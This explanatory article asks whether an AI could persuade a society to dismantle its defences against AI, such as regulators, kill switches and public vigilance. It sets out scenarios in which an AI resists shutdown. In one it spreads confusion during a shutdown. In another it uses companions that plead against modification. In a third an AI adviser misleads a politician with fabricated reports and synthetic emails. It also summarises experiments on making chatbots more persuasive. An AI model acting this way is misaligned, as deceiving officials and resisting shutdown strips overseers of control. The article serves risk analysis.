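# Can an AI persuade a whole society to drop its defences against it?

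## What are a society's defences against AI, and what would persuading people to drop them involve?

Societal defences against artificial intelligence (AI) are the laws, institutions, technical oversight and public willingness to act that let a society restrain AI systems or switch them off. Most are new, and several exist only as bills or recommendations. In some accounts of AI catastrophe, an AI system persuades large numbers of people to give up these defences. Whether this could work depends on how persuasive an AI can be, who controls each defence, how opinions move through a population, and how often a change of opinion changes what a government does.

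### The defences and the people who can lift them

The most familiar defence is legislation enforced by a regulator. The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (the kind that run chatbots) through the AI Office. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to it, including its source code (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 92*). It may also request that a company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats these as the most extreme measures. Before the Commission makes such a request, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make the company's promises legally binding.

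Staff at AI companies test models and write safety frameworks, which set out the dangers the company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders have had limited means of checking this work. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recently signed two laws meant to improve this. One creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and the other sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. A bolder proposal, described in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026), would place independent third parties inside the leading companies to verify their safety frameworks.

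A Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

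The term "kill switch" covers many separate controls over an AI system. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji published by the research centre CSET in November 2026, describes switches at many levels, from chips and data centres to software and network connections. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control, which may not be the company that built the AI. An intervention can be as narrow as blocking one internet address or as broad as disconnecting a whole data centre.

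California may soon have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, as recommended in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, calls it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

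Another defence is public vigilance, which includes users who report strange behaviour, voters who care about AI and journalists who keep asking about it. Governments occasionally give it a formal channel. StateScoop describes Engaged California, a state platform where residents comment on how AI affects work, public services and the economy. More often, vigilance helps by prompting action on the other defences. Newsom's office linked the November recommendations to dozens of incidents in which AI models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, and public alarm gives politicians a reason to respond to such incidents.

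Different people could lift each of these defences, and they would do it in different ways.

| Defence | Who could lift it | How they would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation and regulators | Legislators; officials; voters, through elections | Repeal or override the law, or leave its powers unused |
| Oversight inside AI companies | Executives, safety staff, outside auditors | Weaken the tests, wave a model through, ignore a warning |
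| Security agencies | Ministers and agency heads | Judge that a threat needs no response |
| Power to shut systems down | The official who gives the order; the operators who carry it out | Decline to give the order, delay it or refuse it |
| Public vigilance | Users, voters, journalists | Stop watching and stop objecting |

Vigilance is the only defence that millions of people control directly. The public influences the others indirectly, through elections and pressure, and a handful of people could lift some of them without any change in public opinion.

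A society can also fail to put up a defence. Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a draft by two members of Congress that would override state AI laws for three years. Ordinary politics is enough to explain both. They matter here because stalling a bill is usually easier than repealing a statute, so campaigners have an advantage against a defence that is still only a proposal.

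### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is changing what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. It includes honest argument. If an AI system truthfully pointed out that an auditing rule was expensive and caught nothing, and a legislature repealed the rule, that would be persuasion, and the repeal might be good policy. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, which means leading them to believe something false, or by bypassing their judgement. A chatbot could manipulate a lonely user without making a single false statement, by playing on the user's fear of losing it.

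An AI can persuade people without planning to. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and they deliberately leave out intent. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer assigned to check whether the company's chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. After many conversations he concluded that it was sentient, although Google had never meant the system to convince him of that.

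Lemoine's case shows the difference between persuading one person and persuading a population. He was thoroughly convinced, worked at the company concerned, and went public, but his supervisor dismissed the claim and put him on leave. Persuading a society means reaching enough people to change what the country does. One person's conviction isn't enough, however deep, unless that person controls the defences. Burtell and Woodside worry that AI could reach a whole population by holding personal conversations with millions of people at once, whereas older campaigns had to persuade some people and wait for them to persuade others. They suggest that this could change mass opinion quickly enough to catch political institutions unprepared.

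### The steps between a message and a lifted defence

To remove a defence, a mass campaign must reach people and convince them. Their new view must then outlast opponents' replies and forgetting, and lead them to act. Finally, their actions must change a decision by whichever institution controls the defence.

The distinction between the first two steps, reception and acceptance, is central to *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) by the political scientist John Zaller. A person receives a message by encountering and understanding it, and accepts it if it then persuades them. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller credits the idea to earlier research, including 1968 work by the psychologist William McGuire. Zaller combined it with other findings in a single model of how the public forms opinions.

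Two assumptions of that model have opposite effects on how easily attentive people are persuaded. Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, give both in Zaller's wording. The more a person engages with an issue, the more likely they are to receive messages about it. And people resist arguments that clash with their existing leanings, but only so far as they know enough to notice the clash. Attentive citizens therefore hear nearly everything and reject much of it, while inattentive ones hear very little but would accept most of what they heard. The chance that a message changes someone is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received. In made-up figures, an attentive opponent might have a 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, chance of changing, someone who ignores politics 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%, and someone in between 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

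Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, note that in Zaller's theory, reception depends on a message's intensity as well as on the listener's political awareness. A more intense campaign reaches more of the inattentive public, where resistance is weakest. Rules about AI audits and shutdown orders are technical and new, so many people may lack the background to recognise when a message conflicts with what they care about. These people are also unlikely to pay attention to the message.

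Opponents also respond to persuasion campaigns. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the two-step model to citizens who face two opposing flows of messages at once, as they usually do in a public controversy. A campaign that would succeed unopposed may achieve little when the opposing messages are equally intense.

Forgetting is harder to see because of how surveys work. In Zaller's model, people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily. A researcher who asks the question minutes after the message therefore measures its influence near the peak. Burtell and Woodside, drawing on the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, similarly warn that a person may seem persuaded but show no lasting change in behaviour.

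Hovland's group also distinguished opinions, the answers a person usually gives to a particular question, from attitudes, the inclination to approach or avoid someone or something. Burtell and Woodside expect the dangerous effects of persuasion to come mostly through attitudes, since these are more closely tied to behaviour. Zaller reports a finding by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz that American voters adopt their party leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. This gap between opinion and action protects a society more when people must act to remove a defence, as they must to repeal a law. Vigilance lapses when people do nothing, so a campaign against it can largely skip the step from opinion to action.

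The last link, from the public to the institution, is looser than people are usually taught. In his 2012 essay, Zaller describes parties as coalitions of interest groups and activists who want particular policies. He sees no reason to expect a party to offer a policy simply because voters want it, though he concedes that he has no strong evidence for this larger picture. If he is right, a campaign could shift the polls on AI without changing the law, because organised groups insisted on keeping it. But politicians also act on opinions that they only expect the public to have. Zaller writes that in 1963 President Kennedy believed voters would throw him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism, although polls of the time showed no such depth of feeling. An official who wrongly believed that the public had tired of AI regulation might drop it even if public opinion had not changed.

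### How researchers measure persuasion

An invented trial shows how the usual measures relate to each other. Each of a town's 2,000 adults rates a law that lets officials shut down AI systems, from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for). Researchers invite a random 1,000 of them to talk with a chatbot that argues against the law. The other 1,000 are the control group and get no invitation. Their average rating of 60 shows what opinion would have been without the chatbot. Of the people invited, 950 ignore the message and also average 60. The other 50 talk with the chatbot, and their average drops from 60 to 40.

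For those 50 people the effect is 20 percentage points, the unit for a difference between two percentages or between two scores on a 0-to-100 scale. (In percent, a drop from 60 to 40 is a drop of about 33%.) The intent-to-treat effect compares everyone invited with everyone in the control group, whether or not they took up the invitation. EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About* defines it as the effect of giving someone the opportunity to receive a treatment. The whole invited group averages (50 × 40 + 950 × 60) ÷ 1,000 = 59, so the intent-to-treat effect is one point. Multiplying the 5% of people reached by 20 points each gives the same answer.

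Comparing the people who talked with the chatbot to everybody who did not could give a misleading estimate of its effect. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* explains that people who take up an offer are likely to differ from those who turn it down. If the 50 people who talked with the chatbot had disliked the law more than the others did from the start, the comparison would attribute that existing difference to the chatbot.

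Studies also ask their questions on different scales. To compare results, researchers divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers are spread. Cochrane (2021), a network that reviews medical evidence, calculates this by subtracting the control group's average from the treated group's and dividing by the pooled SD of the two groups. If answers in the town have an SD of 25 points, the chatbot's effect is 0.8 SD on the people who talked with it and 0.04 SD on everyone invited. The same shift in points is a larger number of SDs when people's answers are closer together.

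The figure readers usually see depends on the type of study. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, typically for pay, assign them a message or a conversation and then question them. Paying participants ensures that they take in the message, so the result is close to the 20 points. A field experiment takes place in people's ordinary lives or in a real campaign, where most people can ignore the message, so its intent-to-treat effect is closer to the 1 point.

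Both numbers in the invented town are correct. The first is the effect of a conversation on a willing listener, and the second is the effect of the campaign on the town. Even the smaller effect can matter when the margin is narrow. In a referendum, losing one percentage point of support would defeat a law that 50.4% of voters supported, but not one that 65% supported.

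## By what routes could persuasion disable those defences?

Writers on AI risk describe several ways in which persuasion could weaken a society's defences, and these differ enormously in how many people would have to change their minds. Turning a large country against its AI laws would require persuading millions of voters, while stopping a shutdown order might require persuading only one official. Some routes do not require anyone to become friendlier towards AI.

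### Who does the persuading

In some accounts, an AI persuades people in pursuit of its own goals. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a system that cannot yet act in the world by itself and so convinces humans to act for it. However, Tadepalli sees no evidence so far that AI persuasion works outside studies.

In other accounts, people use AI to persuade others. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo took this view in a 2020 essay, *Persuasion Tools*, for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Its subtitle raises the possibility of an AI takeover "without takeoff or agency", meaning without a sudden jump in ability or an AI that pursues goals. His persuasion tools include software that analyses an audience, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that tell a human what to say next. The main worry in *Sophistry on steroids?* (2025), a philosophical article,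 is that a few powerful actors will use persuasive AI to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions.

Sometimes nobody intends the persuasion. As the AI researcher Beth Barnes points out in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), a company that trains its AI on customers' approval will tend to get a system that tells customers what they want to hear and confirms their mistaken beliefs.

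A law can punish a company for running a deceptive campaign, but it cannot deter an AI with its own goals in the same way. Guarding against such an AI depends on technical work to monitor AI systems and to align them, which means getting them to pursue the goals their developers intend.

Barnes was unsure whether persuasion was a separate threat. It might be one example of the difficulty of alignment, or just one of the ways the world would change over the next decade or two. She argued that once AI systems were better than humans at strategic planning, the main danger would be that they sought power, and manipulation would be only one of their methods. Persuasion would matter separately if it became powerful well before that, or if developers solved alignment in a narrow sense and persuasive AI still distorted how people reflect on their values.

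She therefore estimated the chance that various kinds of persuasive AI would become feasible at least a year before AI could make long-range strategic plans. She gave 15% to "highly competent" persuasion, meaning that about half of the people who talked to such an AI would trust it above other sources for the next few days, even after a warning that it might lie. She gave 30% to a companion with about as much influence as a charismatic, opinionated partner, and 30% to an assistant that people relied on to filter their information. She called the numbers "very made-up".

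Barnes estimated that the part of the persuasion problem distinct from alignment is perhaps a tenth the size of the alignment problem. Because the two overlap, she thought it might be equally reasonable to say that a quarter of catastrophes resembling alignment failures would involve society-wide persuasion. Linch (2026) gives persuasion much more weight in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, treating it as a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover.

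### Converting a majority

The most obvious route is to change what most people want. The campaign convinces voters that the restraints on AI are unnecessary or harmful. They keep that view until an election, and legislators then repeal the restraints. In an imaginary country of 100 million voters, 65% support a law that lets officials shut down AI systems. At least 15 million supporters would have to abandon the law before it lost its majority.

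Burtell and Woodside give two reasons to think AI might persuade a whole society, besides its capacity to hold millions of personal conversations at once. First, people tend to conform to the views around them, so a persuader can move them by making an opinion look more popular than it is. The Chinese government reportedly enlists people to post in its favour to create this impression, and automated accounts would do the same much more cheaply. Second, machines might come to hold most of a society's persuasive power. Human beliefs might then closely follow those of the machines, and so depend on the few people who run them or on the machines' incentives. For instance, an AI with an incentive to make its users more predictable or more profitable might persuade them of whatever had that effect.

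They also list reasons why AI might persuade less well than humans. It has no body, and people use gestures and mannerisms to decide whom to trust. Many people distrust new technology, especially if they distrust the company or government behind it. When they wrote in 2023, nobody yet knew whether people conform to a machine in a private conversation as they do to a group of humans.

Even a persuasive campaign may not produce the opinion its organisers wanted. Burtell and Woodside recall that Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but his readers demanded food safety standards. Similarly, if a campaign against AI oversight convinced voters that the regulators were incompetent, the voters might ask for better regulators.

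Barnes found little evidence of a cheap way to change political beliefs on a large scale. She noted that only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. She also argued that humans should have evolved some resistance to manipulation by strangers, because people who were easy to manipulate would have fared badly. But she thought that existing campaigns had little personal time with each voter, so advertising and canvassing may be poor guides to the influence of an AI that someone talks to every day. She suggested comparing that influence with a spouse's.

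### Doubt, quarrels and party lines

A persuader who only wants to prevent action doesn't need to change people's basic views. In a November 2026 lecture, Paul Christiano, a researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, described how this might work in a shutdown (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In his scenario, a government tries to reassert control over an AI, and the AI spreads confusion about what is happening. Ordinary people cannot tell whether the AI caused the trouble or whether a government or a technology company is abusing AI. The AI could also recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other.

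For this to work, enough people must be unsure when the decision is made. They don't have to like the AI or stay unsure for long. A week of confusion could delay an emergency order, though it would be useless for winning an election a year later.

Quarrels can have the same effect as doubt. Kokotajlo ends his essay with a very short fictional story by Jack Clark, set in 2030, in which online criticism of a government's "Rule 470" is growing. A general tells his staff to start a conflict with at least three sides and make sure none of them wins. Within hours, people have stopped discussing the rule and are arguing about how rules get made. Humans give the orders in the story, but an AI could use the same tactic to protect itself.

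Suppose the 65% who support a shutdown law in the imaginary country divide over how to write it: 25% back one version, 22% another and 18% a third. The other 35% want no law. If each camp refuses any version but its own, "no law" is the most popular option, although nobody has changed their mind about whether officials should have the power. In practice legislators bargain, so the quarrel would block a law only if it were bitter enough to stop them from compromising.

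Paralysis mostly threatens defences that need a new decision, such as a bill or a shutdown order. An established regulator can keep working while the public argues, and deadlock protects existing laws from repeal as well as blocking new ones.

Party politics could make a quarrel last. If a persuader linked AI safety with one party, the other party's leaders would come out against it. Their voters would tend to follow them, as Gabriel Lenz found American voters do on major issues. The persuader would then need to win over only some party leaders and enough legislators to block a bill. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can hold up most legislation. The AI Kill Switch Act has bipartisan support, which it could lose in this way.

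Ordinary rivalry between parties might be enough without a deliberate plan of this kind, which neither Kokotajlo nor Barnes describes. Kokotajlo expects stronger ideologies to make people less willing to compromise, at a time when societies have large new problems to solve together. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, the public is loudly angry about disinformation, but the proposed remedies are partisan, such as allowing only content that agrees with a particular view. A partisan split would not always weaken the defences, though. A party that made AI safety its cause might pass strong laws when it won power, and the danger would come when it lost.

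### A devoted minority

A small group that cares intensely about an issue can sometimes outweigh a large one that cares a little. Barnes imagines AI companies facing an unwelcome regulation when many of their customers have AI companions. The companies use the companions to win sympathy, and users hear that their companion "is afraid of getting modified or shut down". Users who have become attached to their companions then campaign against the regulation, so politicians hear from them constantly and rarely hear from people who mildly support it.

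This route requires persuading far fewer people than a majority, but each person's views have to change much more. In Barnes's central scenario for the following ten years, 1% of people have given money to an AI-based cult or regularly chat with an AI that promotes one. That would be a million people in a country of 100 million adults. She did not suggest that they could disable a government's defences. In her scenario, the authorities shut down any cult that gets too big, although this feeds a conspiracy theory that the government is killing AIs that have discovered the truth.

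Such a group's political influence would depend on how parties work. If parties are coalitions of organised groups and activists, as John Zaller describes them, a million committed campaigners could have more influence than many millions of people with weakly held opinions. The campaigners would still have to compete with other organised groups, including any that wanted AI restrained.

Chatbots might plead even if companies don't ask them to. A reader of Barnes's essay asked GPT-3, an early language model, for its opinion of a bill to stop chatbots from persuading people. In five attempts it supported the bill twice, opposed it twice and once gave a muddled answer. The reader argued that chatbots would pick up such pleas from public debate, and that whether they kept making them would depend on which answers training rewarded. If users preferred a chatbot that talked about its feelings,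 it might come to denounce the bill without anyone planning it.

The group could be smaller still if its members had useful skills. In the discussion under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* (2026), an essay on how an AI might gain power through people, one reader imagines an AI bringing together five capable people who trust each other because they all trust it. They might improve its abilities, discredit its opponents or win over a politician who normally avoids computers. But the same reader notes that the most useful recruits would be engineers, security experts and the like, many of them young men, and that this group seems surprisingly resistant to becoming attached to AI.

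### A few decision-makers

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, one cabinet secretary would decide whether to order a shutdown. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes how an AI might gain such a person's trust.

The essay's example is a busy politician with an AI adviser that is nearly always right. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. Over the next month, the evidence seems to mount. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent. A think-tank report fabricated by the AI makes his past advice look poor. Emails from constituents, some of them synthetic, demand the opposite of what he recommends. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the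 AI supplies the weakest arguments it can find.

In this story, the AI earns trust by being useful, then makes a false claim that looks like its true ones. Most of what seems to confirm the claim also comes from the AI. No single message has to be extraordinarily convincing. According to the essay, a powerful AI could probably talk most people into something "slightly crazy", such as distrusting a loyal colleague, but not into believing that 1 + 1 = 3.

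According to the essay, governments are already adopting AI, which counters the objection that they will do so too slowly for this to happen. In January 2026 the US Defense Secretary announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. Exposing the lie might not change the politician's mind, the essay argues, because the AI may also choose and summarise what the politician reads, and people often keep false beliefs after others try to correct them. A competing AI could reveal the deception, but it might collude with the first or lack access to the evidence. The politician might also dismiss the disagreement between the AIs as a routine error.

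The argument starts from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that AI systems are hard to align, collude with each other and face no special precautions. It also requires the AI to have more influence than is obvious at first. Politicians have always relied on experts whose work they could not check themselves, and they cope by consulting rival experts, staff and opponents. To deceive one person, the AI in the story had to influence nearly all of those sources and so control most of what that person saw and heard. An official who kept a few advisers with no connection to the AI would be much harder to fool.

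*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes the head of an AI company as an easier target. People who lead such companies already expect AI to turn out well and, like everyone, are biased towards what they helped to create. An AI that won one of them over could gain access to the company's users and to the software that its models write for others. An AI could also back several ambitious politicians at once and concentrate on whichever made progress. The essay cites dictators such as Lenin as evidence that one person can gain control of a state. But it concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, and reports a friend's objection that societies, unlike software, notice a new form of attack and adapt.

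The number of decision-makers who matter depends on the defence. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by an advocate of AI regulation, singles out roughly 100 to 1,000 of the most influential policymakers worldwide. It estimates that most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. If so, many may have no settled opinion, which would give campaigners on either side a chance to persuade them. Persuading any one policymaker would still leave other defences in place, because no single person controls all the defences.

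### Slowly worsening collective judgement

A society could also keep its defences in law but become too confused or divided to use them well. Kokotajlo argues that this could happen without any one dramatic success of persuasion. Political and religious ideologies already compete for followers. Some get better persuasion tools than others and use them to recruit outsiders and keep members loyal. Larger movements have more money and data, so their tools improve faster. The likely result is a world with fewer, stronger ideologies whose members are harder to reach with contrary evidence. Such a society would be worse at solving problems, including AI.

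Small advantages matter in this argument because they compound. Kokotajlo says software that raised an idea's rate of replication by 10% would be a big deal. If two ideas started out equally popular and one spread 10% faster in each round of sharing, it would be almost eleven times as common as its rival after 25 rounds. The gap would stop growing once the rival's supporters had equally good tools.

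Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation and did not expect AI propaganda to drive the world insane. He thought that persuasion tools would probably improve gradually, that defences would improve too, and that collective judgement would deteriorate but not massively. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment. He thought it possible but improbable that truth would win if every side had excellent tools for making arguments, because two decades of the internet did not seem to have had that effect.

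Barnes described a more extreme version, in which people become so afraid of manipulation that they let their families see only material that fits their own ideology, and groups become almost completely cut off from each other. In a reply to her essay, Kokotajlo said that a much more ordinary scenario worried him. In that scenario, AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubles the effect of partisan media, without any charming chatbots. The ideologies with access to the technology then expand at the expense of the others.

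*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a decline in which persuasion plays a smaller part. Companies, governments and producers of culture replace people with AI because it is more competitive, and those who refuse lose out to those who don't. Institutions have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers and audiences. As that need disappears, so does much of their reason to listen to people. Companies that profit from the change spend some of their new wealth on influencing policy and public opinion, which lets them replace more people and grow richer. This can happen without any AI seeking power or anyone coordinating the process.

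This process could happen without the public being persuaded of anything in particular. Voters could keep wanting AI restrained while their wishes had less and less effect. Even perfect resistance to propaganda would remove only one of the causes and would not stop the process.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) connects this kind of decline with an AI takeover. Bales argues that AI could cause several harms at once, including cyberattacks, unemployment and disinformation, and that each could weaken a society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality can lead to unrest that weakens the state, and it can shield the rich from harms they would otherwise have a reason to fix. Emergencies use up money and attention. At its peaks, for example, Covid left British health services with little spare capacity. Disinformation leaves people more ignorant and less able to agree on what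 is wrong.

Bales argues that a society in the middle of such a crisis would be less likely to notice an attempted AI takeover, agree to act and coordinate a response. AI systems might also hold a lot of power already. A less capable AI could then succeed where it would have failed against a healthy society. This is his reply to sceptics about AI takeover, who often assume that humans would recognise an attempt and resist it. He claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to deserve study. He deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong and leaves out benefits such as AI that detects disinformation. He also thinks disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far.

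### What evidence would count against each route

Because the routes make such different demands, a finding that rules out one may say little about another.

| Route | Who would have to change | What would have to change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting a majority | Millions of voters | Their view of whether to restrain AI | Large campaigns barely move votes |
| Doubt and quarrels | Enough people to delay or block a decision | Their certainty, or their willingness to compromise | Governments and publics act promptly in confused emergencies |
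| Party lines | Some party leaders and a blocking share of legislators | Which side they take | Parties go on cooperating on AI laws under pressure |
| A devoted minority | Perhaps 1% of adults, or a few skilled people | Their loyalties and how they spend their time | Attached users do not organise, or politicians ignore them |
| A few decision-makers | From one official to several hundred | Whom they trust, or one decision | Officials with independent advice catch the AI's errors |
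| Worsening judgement | Most people, slightly | How well they sort true claims from false ones | Public knowledge holds steady as AI use grows |

Persuasion is usually measured as an average effect, which suits the first of these routes but can miss others completely. Suppose people rate a shutdown law from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25 points. A campaign that raised the ratings of a random half by 10 points and lowered those of the other half by 10 would leave the average unchanged. The standard deviation would rise to about 27, so researchers could detect the new division by looking at the spread of answers.

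A devoted minority would be harder to detect. If a campaign lowered the ratings of a random 1% of people by 50 points each and affected nobody else, the average rating would fall by half a point and the standard deviation would rise only to about 25.5. Researchers might reasonably report that the campaign had failed to persuade the public, even though in a country of 100 million adults it would have turned a million people sharply against the law. To find those people, researchers would have to look for large changes in individuals' ratings.

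## How far can an AI move someone who agrees to talk with it?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, a text conversation of about ten minutes with a chatbot typically moved people's views on a political issue by around 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Opinions of presidential candidates moved less, while beliefs about conspiracy theories that people were already unsure of often moved more. In the most recent studies, chatbots were more persuasive than campaign adverts and champion debaters. Because these were survey experiments, what Zaller calls reception was almost guaranteed, and the results measure acceptance.

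### Opinions on political issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement, exchanged messages with a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and then rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. They used 19 models and 707 issues, and compared the results with a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, which took nine minutes. The average shift was 9.4 points.

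Hackenburg and colleagues report 76,977 participants in their abstract, whereas Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the same journal, refers to more than 77,000 surveys. In a preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues break the total down into three separate studies, with 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants. Anyone who joined more than one study would be counted more than once, so it is safer to read the total as a count of responses than of different people. The number of persuasive conversations is higher, at over 91,000, because some participants had more than one.

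Talking with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved people about 50% more than reading a persuasive message from the same model. The messages were 200 words long, and the participants who read them could not reply. GPT-4o's message moved them by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9.

The researchers then examined what makes a model more persuasive, starting with its scale, roughly the amount of computing used in its initial training. Each tenfold increase in computing went with an extra 1.6 points. The pattern was clear among open models that the researchers had given identical further training, but it was not reliable among the leading commercial models, which each company trains further in its own way.

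This further training, called post-training, mattered a good deal. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the post-training between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers also post-trained models specifically to persuade. In the method that worked, a second model scored at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring one. This added 2.3 points to open models and about 0.6 to commercial ones. It raised one small open model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o, so a persuader doesn't need access to the largest systems. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no measurable effect on persuasion.

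The written instructions a model receives before a conversation, called a prompt, had an effect of similar size. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some techniques that human campaigners use, including drawing out people's own views first and appealing to their moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

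Personalisation added least. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in later studies also details such as age, education and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than one point. The result somewhat eases the fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring its arguments to each of them. But the models had only what fits on a short questionnaire, far less than an AI companion could learn from daily conversation.

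The researchers picked the combinations of model, prompt, personalisation and training that they expected to work best. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the factual claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

### Choosing between candidates

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI persuasion on opinions that people tend to hold more firmly. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the chatbots to be positive, respectful and factual, and to acknowledge the voter's own views, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence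 voters?*.

Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. She said this was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 elections. But other studies had tested the adverts on different people, and their effect is easy to exceed. Argyle notes that the average persuasive effect of an American political campaign is often zero.

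Scientific American reports that the researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections and found larger effects. The largest shift was among 500 Americans who discussed a local ballot measure. Argyle thinks earlier research would predict this pattern. Voters know a lot about national candidates and take cues from their party, while their views on less prominent policies are more flexible. The chatbots were also more persuasive when they discussed a candidate's policies rather than personality, and they had little or no effect on people who already supported the candidate.

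A law on AI shutdowns is currently more like the ballot measure than the presidential race, because few voters have thought about it and neither American party has made it a test of party loyalty. Opinions on it may be easier to change than the American election results suggest.

Argyle concluded from the *Science* and *Nature* studies that AI was a very good persuader on the average political issue but probably not a superhuman one. However, neither study had tested a human persuader alongside the AI.

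### Campaign adverts and differences between models

Researchers who did make that comparison at first found no advantage for AI. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), some participants talked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others watched a 30- to 60-second campaign advert. Across three issues, the conversations and the adverts were about equally persuasive.

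Newer models did better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 American participants. In the first, in August 2025, a chatbot or a video argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average.

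These numbers look larger than those in the *Science* study partly because they measure how many people changed sides, rather than how far the average person moved. A person who goes from 45 to 55 on a 100-point scale moves only 10 points but crosses from opposition to support. If many people start near the middle, a modest average shift can turn a large share of them into supporters.

The chatbots also beat the adverts on the minimum wage, by 13.6 points to 5.9, but this result is weaker because a technical fault had replaced the video with a blank page, and Chen and colleagues had to adjust a figure from the earlier study instead. In both cases, participants also spent longer with the chatbot, which typically wrote over 600 words, more than most people can read in a minute. The experiment therefore shows that a conversation is more persuasive than an advert, but not that it is more persuasive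 per minute.

Some models were more persuasive than others. In the second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the share of people on its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error on these overall figures are wide, but a Claude model also ranked first and Grok last in most of the separate comparisons. The most effective instructions also varied by model. A prompt to use information, of the kind that had worked best in the *Science* study, slightly helped Claude and Grok but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0.

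### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

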